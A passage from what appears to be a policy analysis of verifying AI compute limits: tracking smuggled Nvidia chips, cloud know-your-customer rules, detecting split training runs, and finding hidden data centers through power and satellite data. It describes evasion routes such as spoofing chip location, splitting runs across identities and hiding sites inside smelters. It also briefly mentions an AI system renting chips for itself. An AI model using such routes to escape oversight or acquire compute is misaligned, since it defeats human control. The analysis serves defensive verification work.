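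Comparing chip imports with a physical count exposed a discrepancy at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. About 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, are therefore unexplained, the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" at a nuclear plant. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

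A register needs repeated checks, however, because an inspection at delivery shows only where the chips are on that day. Epoch AI's cases include a broker's $120 million order, so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, looked for individual chips in documents. The study, which the Washington research group C4ADS published in September, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It describes three pathways:

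- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership import chips on a large scale. The example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

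The first two pathways are well documented but account for very few chips. The 56 chips are less than 0.01% of Epoch AI's estimate, though Kondi warns that the findings almost certainly understate the problem. The findings are more useful for showing why the records miss chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that contracts often list the chips inside large orders for many products. In one contract, a state-owned institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. An inventory organized by serial number would not depend on how a contract describes the purchase.

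Public documents can still provide leads. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 companies using more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records.

Newer restricted chips are also reaching China. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported on November 28, 2026, that racks of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, had turned up in a Chinese data center with links to a former Megaspeed employee. A single site can't show how much restricted hardware is in Chinese data centers.

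Chip tracking would probably work better under a treaty than it did in these cases, because the United States had no register and China had no reason to help it. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, and American newspapers found dozens of dealers advertising them in 2024. If Chinese law required owners to declare their chips, many of these chips would presumably enter the inventory without an investigation. Smuggled chips would be harder to trace if the Chinese government itself wanted an undeclared reserve, because American sales records would not show who in China holds them.

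### What the missing chips could train

At 40% utilization over a 100-day run, as assumed earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than four times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists. Epoch AI's range corresponds to 1.0 × 10^27 to 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Probably no one controls all these chips. Dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. Those 2,000 chips would allow a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's notification threshold but seven times the limit in the MIRI draft. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in the Super Micro case amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's if they all reached one owner. Smaller runs would need only a tiny share of the missing chips, as the table shows.

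| Run completed in 100 days | H100-equivalents needed | Share of a world stock of 20 million | Share of 660,000 smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | 0.14% | 4.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 | 0.014% | 0.44% |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | 0.0014% | 0.044% |

### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors can't keep visiting every chip, so several proposals would have chips report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

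maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is usually much shorter. Replies to servers in several places narrow the area further.

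A slow reply proves little, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. Even a fast reply shows only that something holding the private key is nearby. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness, and they doubt that existing chips with such a key, including the H100, could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

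Fitting a secure processor next to each existing chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering, is faster than designing better-protected chips. Scher and Thiergart think this might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But engineers need physical access to each chip to install the processor, so an authority has to find the chip first.

Location checks are therefore better at keeping an inventory accurate than at completing it. If a registered chip stops responding, inspectors know which one to look for and where it last was. They would not know to look for an unregistered chip smuggled in 2024, which would never have responded at all.

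American export rules currently rely heavily on sellers, requiring exporters to trace their chips through the supply chain to the final users. C4ADS found in July 2026 that enforcement still had gaps, and in September Kondi was still calling for meaningful checks on users after the sale.

### Chips made in China

Even perfect American records would not include the chips that Chinese companies design and make. Huawei, the largest of these companies, produces far less than Nvidia. According to a ranking by Voronoi, a data-graphics site, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, against Nvidia's 2.96 million. CFR, an American think tank, calculates that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

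Even so, one quarter of Huawei's shipments could perform about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a single site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei Ascend chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s, nearly three times the number needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Outsiders also know much less about these chips. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI gives a range of 6,250 to 25,000 chips for one Ascend model and cautions against taking it too literally. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound. Epoch AI's public list of data centers covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, but only three of its 86 sites are in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*.

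To close this gap, China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors. Inspectors might also be able to roughly estimate the most chips Huawei could have built from how much high-bandwidth memory it had received. Epoch AI identifies this memory, a component of AI chips, as Huawei's main constraint until about 2028. Smuggled memory would make the estimate less reliable.

### Would an inventory begun now be complete enough?

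For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that two cooperating governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. This is the most specific claim that an inventory could work. If the world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone is more than twice that, so the governments would have to find over half of the smuggled chips and miss almost none of the rest of the stock. That seems possible with China's cooperation but very unlikely without it.

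An audit could test the claim. The auditors should draw serial numbers from the factories' production records, because a sample from the register would only confirm that declared chips exist. They would then ask to see each chip or its certificate of destruction. If they can account for every one, Shavit's sampling formula gives the largest share that could still be missing. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 29,000 chips, counting each H100-equivalent as one chip. To be 95% confident that fewer than that were missing out of 20 million, auditors would have to trace about 2,100 chips without a single failure. For 10^25 FLOP they would have to trace about 21,000, and for 10^24 FLOP about 210,000.

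The first of these audits would be cheap, but today it would almost certainly fail. If 3% of all chips have been smuggled, a sample of 2,100 should include about 60 smuggled chips. Honest owners would also cause failures, because many have presumably thrown away broken chips without keeping proof. If only 1% of all chips were discarded this way, auditors could not tell those 200,000 chips from hidden ones.

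It would therefore make sense to audit old and new chips separately. For chips made after the inventory begins, every serial number should lead to a chip or a certificate, and a single one that leads to neither would justify an investigation. For older chips, the authority could publish the number unaccounted for as an upper limit on how many someone might be hiding. That number would shrink as owners came forward and old hardware wore out, which takes several years. Until then, an inventory could support a claim that new chips are not being diverted, but it could not rule out a hidden run of even 10^26 FLOP on old ones.

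Auditors should also look up the serial numbers of any AI chips found by customs officers, police or informants in the register. These chips are not a random sample, but if unregistered ones keep turning up, the inventory is less complete than it appears from its own figures.

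## Whether cloud providers can recognize a customer's undeclared training run

An inventory records who owns each chip, but many AI developers rent them from a cloud provider. To find an undeclared run on rented chips, an authority would need the provider's customer records, and the provider would have to tell training from other work.

### Know-your-customer rules and their source in banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government give cloud providers duties like those of banks. American banks must identify each customer, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. To stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, they must also identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who control it in practice or own at least a quarter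 of it.

A cloud provider would similarly collect a customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of how it will use the chips. These checks would also stop an AI system from renting chips for itself, since only a legal entity could pass them. The duties would begin at a threshold of total FLOP, which Egan and Heim would initially set at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate the total without looking at the customer's work. They would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear. They could also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip once it has been exported.

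Banking also shows how such rules can fail. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting larger sums into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Regulators also did little to enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and many banks ignored them until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, but they expect the burden on cloud providers to be low because only a handful of customers would exceed a GPT-4-level threshold. That argument does not hold for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which a customer can reach with about 290 H100s in 100 days.

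### What American law requires in late 2026

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were. Executive Order 14110 directed providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out in January 2024, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The proposed rule would not have covered an undeclared run by an American customer.

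Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reported in May that Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy, even in data centers inside the United States. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, obtained access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilization these chips could complete a run of more than 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

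The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule in force since November 19, closes part of this gap. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Data centers must investigate their customers and any indirect owners of those customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

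The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold, and they could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The rule therefore applies to much smaller projects than the revoked order did, since the order's threshold was 10^26 FLOP.

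But the rule is meant to keep computing power from certain countries, so whether it applies depends on where a customer is headquartered. It would not cover an American company that rented 29,000 chips for an undeclared run. It also appears not to cover rentals from data centers in the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, so the bureau has little authority over the sale.

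Congress could provide that authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to its sponsor's statement on Capitol Releases. It was still not law in November, when *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that senators were working on tougher measures. A second bill, described in IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A duty to report would be more useful, because a provider that volunteers information about a customer risks losing that customer's business.

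### What a provider can see without reading the customer's data

A customer's identity does not show what its chips are doing, but Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably use data they largely have already to work out what type of work the customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) builds on this argument and describes which data providers collect.

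| Data | Does the provider collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, rental period | Yes, to reserve and bill for them | The most FLOP the customer could have used |
| Traffic between servers and with the outside, energy use | Yes, to monitor the equipment | Whether the chips work together, and the likely type of work |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Some providers do | A better estimate of utilization |
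| Code, training data and settings | No, to protect privacy | How the customer trains the model, and on what |

Network traffic can help a provider recognize a large training run. Developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different portion of the data. After every step, the groups exchange updates to keep the copies identical. This produces heavy, regular traffic inside the cluster and very little with the outside world. In contrast, a finished model that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with the internet, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

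The amount of compute is easier to establish, because the customer's bill sets an upper limit and chip activity data can narrow the range.

Cloud providers are better placed to recognize a training run than an inspector outside the building, and they need no new hardware to do it. But they would have to use their data for a new purpose. Tan notes that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, although they have the technical means. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made workload classification robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

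### Adding up divided work

Compute structuring is the equivalent of dividing a bank deposit: a customer splits a training run so that each part stays below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect this, given five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can support the training of a frontier model.
- These providers can record the data in the first three rows of the table.
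- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first compares each job with three thresholds: total FLOP, FLOP per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It labels a job "training" if the customer has declared it as training or if it reaches all three thresholds. A job that reaches only one or two is "potentially training". If the law requires reports at 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-FLOP threshold at 10^24, so that the provider still notices the parts of a divided run.

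The provider then adds up the compute used by jobs that might be training, combining jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the jobs' combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The speed limit makes it hard to evade the method by training slowly. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be outdated. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s.

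Seferis and Fist also argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a training run but cannot remove the computation that training needs. This is convincing for the size of a workload but less so for its type, because a company that runs a popular model for its users may also need thousands of chips with fast connections. The method would label this work "training" too. In practice it finds large customers, and an inspector still has to find out what they are doing.

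Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies can afford to train frontier models. But the number of alarms depends heavily on the threshold. A world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents could supply at most 20,000 customers with 1,000 chips each. If the legal threshold were 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation would put the speed limit at about ten H100s, little more than a single server, and up to two million customers could have that many.

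In the example of hidden agentic post-training, the first check would flag a run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 rented chips as "potentially training". If the legal threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the second check would then exclude the run because its total compute and speed are both far too low, and the provider would have no reason to act on what it had seen.

Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through possible cases and do not test it on real workloads. They point out that public datasets on cloud use do not represent frontier training. They also name developments that could weaken the method. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the speed limit would have to fall from 1,000 chips to about ten in a little over four years. Better methods for training across separate sites could make the parts of a run harder to connect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*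 (2026) examines this concern more broadly. Anyone can also modify an openly published model with far less compute than its original training took.

### Work spread over several providers

Each provider sees only its own part of a run split across several providers, so recognizing the run requires combining their records. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Reporting to a central body instead would probably avoid this problem. Seferis and Fist would protect privacy by giving that body customer identifiers instead of names. Each identifier would have to be tied to the beneficial owner, or else two subsidiaries of the same company would look like unrelated customers.

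Identity checks are more likely to expose a training run when the customer splits it among more identities. Suppose every provider reports jobs above 10^24 FLOP. A customer who wanted to keep a run of 10^26 FLOP out of the reports would need at least 100 apparently unrelated identities. If each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be exposed is over 99%. The chance falls to 40% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs only ten identities, and a run below 10^24 FLOP needs no false identities because it would not be reported.

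The assumption of fewer than ten providers is also weaker for smaller runs, because many more companies could supply 290 chips than 29,000. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. A reporting system would need nearly all of these potential providers to take part, and the November export rule does not solve this problem. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the rule's threshold applies to a single data center or to several that operate as a linked network, so an authority would have to combine the records of unrelated sites itself.

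### When the provider has no reason to report

Know-your-customer rules work only if the provider is willing to report its customer. Some of the largest AI developers own their data centers, and Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them so that a company could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But a company that reports on itself provides no independent check on its declarations. Nor does a state-owned provider that rents chips to a secret government project.

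American policy already depends on providers in this position. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese company would have to enforce an American restriction, possibly against customers that its own government favors. The United States could not confirm from the company's paperwork alone that it was doing so.

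Banking offers a partial answer in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards against money laundering and calls on its members to take countermeasures. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department may similarly impose import restrictions or stricter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure could work on a small country that wants American chips, but it is less likely to work on China, which, as Tan recounts, responded to an earlier expansion of export controls by restricting its exports of rare earths.

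Restricting a rival's access to chips can also make its training runs harder to detect. A Chinese laboratory that rents from an American provider leaves records within reach of American authorities, but it may leave none if it moves to chips in China. Tan counts this loss of intelligence among the arguments against cloud restrictions. Egan and Heim likewise oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers and prefer monitoring with targeted limits. They are probably right when the aim is to find undeclared runs, because a monitored rental is easier to check than a chip in an unknown building.

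### Whether a provider can check an exemption

If a customer declares a large run as training for a Scientist AI, the provider can confirm the customer's identity, the number of chips and roughly how much compute the run used, but it cannot confirm what the training is for. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider needs direct access to code and data to verify details such as the type of training data. It would need the same access to check whether the training rewards a model for pursuing goals. Egan and Heim add that some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that even the provider cannot look at the customer's data.

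The November rule will test a simpler version of this problem. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data center that relies on the exemption has to know that a Chinese customer's chips are used for these systems, which ownership records cannot establish.

In future, customers might prove such claims with hardware that keeps the model and data secret. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this hardware into AI chips and servers would take two to four years. Until then, a government could grant the exemption only if inspectors may examine the code. The provider's records would show which chips and dates the inspectors need to ask about.

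An authority could help providers catch hidden training that follows an exempt run by giving them a list of companies that hold large exempt models. For those companies only, providers would report any possible training above, say, 10^23 FLOP (about 29 H100s for 100 days), much as banks examine risky customers more closely. Inspectors would then learn of the 290-chip run without receiving reports on everyone else who rents a few servers. This would not help if the developer had published the exempt model or a thief had copied it, because the next customer to train it would not be on the list.

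## Whether power use and satellite images reveal an undeclared data center

An owner who keeps chips in an unregistered building leaves no records with a cloud provider. But the building still needs electricity, and the owner has to remove the heat that chips make from nearly all the electricity they use. An authority could look for the power use or the heat, provided the site is large enough to stand out from ordinary buildings. On the assumptions of the earlier conversion table, a 100-day run draws about 41 megawatts at 10^26 FLOP and about 0.4 megawatts at 10^24 FLOP.

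### The signs and the instruments that see them

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed ten ways to detect unauthorized training and data centers. A country could use five of them without the suspect's consent: remote sensing (observation from satellites or aircraft), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three were inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and the last two relied on chips that report their own location or use. Wasil and colleagues warned that coarse energy measurements might reveal only large violations, but they did not say how large. Researchers have since begun to quantify how well remote sensing and energy monitoring work.

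Epoch AI's *Methodology* for cataloging AI data centers lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often inside a separate building. Commercial satellite photographs can show all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the necessary resolution at 50 centimeters per pixel, or better than 30 centimeters for the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

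Thermal satellites measure the heat that data centers give off. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image showing cooling systems and substations at a bitcoin-mining site in Texas. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. At that size it would give off around 5,000 watts per square meter, roughly five times the power of midday sunlight. That much heat ought to be visible from orbit. But SatVu already knew where the Texas site was, and heat alone does not distinguish bitcoin mining from AI.

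In electricity companies' records, a data center appears as a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Building permits can give an address and an owner, and American air-quality permits often list the number and size of the backup generators. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching procurement records for rogue data centers and mentions a tool that uses Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. Intelligence agencies and informants can learn what a building is for, which the physical signs do not show.

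Construction is the easiest stage to see. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, though they are too coarse to show fans. A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some are built faster. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first 120 megawatts of one campus took less than a year. Even that gives inspectors much more time than a 100-day training run. The article also cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in the surrounding industrial zone. Having so many workers makes a leak more likely, but with so many projects nearby, one more building site would attract little attention.

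### How Epoch AI measured Huawei's Horinger campus

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone are unlikely to hold AI chips because they have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment.

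Cottier and Bye then identified the type, size and number of the cooling units. Epoch AI has a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, that estimates how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power that servers and network equipment use. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The result for the four buildings together was 286 megawatts.

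This is the power the buildings could use, but the images also gave clues to their actual use. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which suggests they were turning. Only three buildings showed such signs, and a public disclosure implied that the fourth was complete but not yet operating in September 2026.

Cottier and Bye converted megawatts to computing power using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They concluded that the campus was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. This gives the figure of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. At 40% utilization, the campus could complete between 1.2 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

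The power estimate is more precise. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger means roughly 200 to 400 megawatts. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, its estimates were very close. For a Google building in Omaha, for example, the model gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other cases, the model's estimates were 77 to 118% of the reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

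Public sources contributed at least as much as the images. Huawei's documents indicated that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and its disclosures gave the speed of the 910C. A secret project would presumably publish neither, so estimating its compute from its power use would be much less certain. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center, uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. If Horinger's four buildings have equal capacity, the three in operation use about 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 25 megawatts with the chips in Colossus 2 and about 77 megawatts with Huawei's. The best chips therefore make a hidden site harder to see, which gives inspectors another reason to worry about chip smuggling.

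### Looking for a site that nobody has named

Cottier and Bye knew where to look, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and only then buys images. Epoch's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county for cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also starts from a vendor's list of addresses and uses images only to confirm them. It warns that both the addresses and the images may be out of date.

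Images are good at exposing false statements about a known site. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier. The same month, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. But the Federation considers optical images poorly suited to finding undiscovered data centers, and says automated detection is still mostly conceptual.

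Analysts sometimes find sites by accident or without a tip. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, Epoch AI came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* describes how private organizations used commercial images to reveal missile sites that Beijing had not disclosed.

Searches for other kinds of sites give some idea of how many false alarms to expect. *OGNet* (2020) describes a model that looks for American oil refineries in aerial images. In tests it found every refinery, and 75% of its detections were correct. When its developers applied it to the whole country, it produced 1,902 candidates, even after they excluded two regions with many false detections. They checked the candidates by hand and found 114 refineries and 336 petroleum terminals. About three-quarters of the candidates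 were neither. The model missed more than a quarter of the refineries in public databases and found only six that the databases did not list.

False alarms are tolerable if someone can dismiss them quickly. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) builds on an earlier search of 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China. In that search, software narrowed the area to about 135 square kilometers, and analysts reviewed the roughly 2,100 candidate sites in about 42 minutes. The region has 16 known missile sites, including two that the search discovered. At the same rate, a search of all China would yield more than 220,000 candidates, which analysts could review in about 75 hours. However, missile sites have a distinctive layout. If a small data center looks like an air-conditioned office, analysts can't identify it from an image, and someone has to visit.

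*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 and tested on data centers themselves. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their main threshold depends on this one analysis. The refinery model also suggests that a classifier with a perfect test score will not be as accurate when searching a whole country.

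### Where the signs fade

A data center's cooling equipment can be expected to change at around 10 megawatts, because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

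A 1-megawatt site typically uses air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of about 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of that size has no distinctive external features. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures show the same ordinary equipment, and aircraft need permission to fly over.

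Some larger sites also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that massive chillers are hard to hide. That is convincing for the largest sites, but Amazon's buildings, which are not designed for concealment, show that a run of 10^26 FLOP does not always require visible chillers.

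Epoch AI's central estimate is that its catalog still misses more than half of the world's AI computing power, but most of that is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. When an authority finds an unfamiliar data center, it is therefore usually one that nobody has cataloged yet rather than one that someone is hiding.

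### Electricity records and reporting duties

Electricity records can reveal a site whose building looks ordinary. They can also be used to estimate the most computation the site could have done. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP on these chips needs about 10,000 megawatt-hours. Scher and colleagues say that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more easily. This is an advantage if, as Daley argues, inspections often fail because countries fear espionage.

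Many customers besides data centers use a lot of power around the clock, including telecom exchanges, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors could visit that many sites. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of mid-size commercial customers have similar loads. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of a million such customers, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

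The European Union already collects some of the necessary information through its Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use to a European database every year. Five hundred kilowatts can power about 390 H100s, which could perform 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. No satellite method can detect a data center nearly that small, but the database relies on operators to report themselves. The directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and a secret government project would most likely fall into that category.

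Such a database would help most if an authority compared it with electricity records. The authority should ask the owner about any steady load of several megawatts that has no entry in the database. The comparison works only if nearly all honest operators file their reports, because otherwise the authority couldn't tell those who forgot from those who are hiding something. Annual reports are also too slow to catch a 100-day run, though inspectors could use them to find the building before the next one.

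American energy surveys are less useful for this purpose. The Energy Information Administration's survey of commercial buildings, the source of the figures on cooling towers, uses a sample to estimate national totals and does not register individual sites. The agency also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, averaging 75 megawatts each. In early 2024 it ordered mining companies to report their electricity use, but it dropped that survey after an industry group and a mining company sued.

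Outsiders know even less about China's total. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts in their own work for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 0.2% of that capacity, so nobody could detect it by subtracting the known sites from a national estimate.

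### Sites inside other heavy users of power

A large load needs large transmission lines, which even public satellite images show. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center today gets its power through buried lines, since burying them is slow and visible. But the lines show only that a site uses a lot of power. Aluminum smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts, so the power lines to a data center in a converted smelter would have a plausible explanation.

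Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every site with unusually high power use, including all aluminum smelters if necessary. They schedule these visits for around the tenth day of an agreement. One visit would usually expose a plant that had been fully converted into a data center. It would make sense to treat these visits as routine, because the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year, and at that rate checking the 137 American cryptocurrency mines would take almost seven years. Those mines arguably deserve priority, since they already have the power and cooling that AI chips need.

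A data center that shares a site with a working factory is harder to recognize, because inspectors would have to see every building. They could also compare the factory's electricity use with its output, much as nuclear inspectors balance accounts of nuclear material. A smelter needs roughly 14 megawatt-hours to make a ton of aluminum, so one that draws 500 megawatts should produce about 860 tons a day. If 41 megawatts of that went to a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the smelter would produce about 70 tons, or 8%, less per day, which inspectors might notice in its sales records. A run of 10^25 FLOP would reduce output by less than 1%, well within the normal variation of a large plant.

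### Estimated detection thresholds

The table gives rough thresholds for a site that nobody is deliberately concealing. It converts power to compute with the earlier assumptions about H100s.

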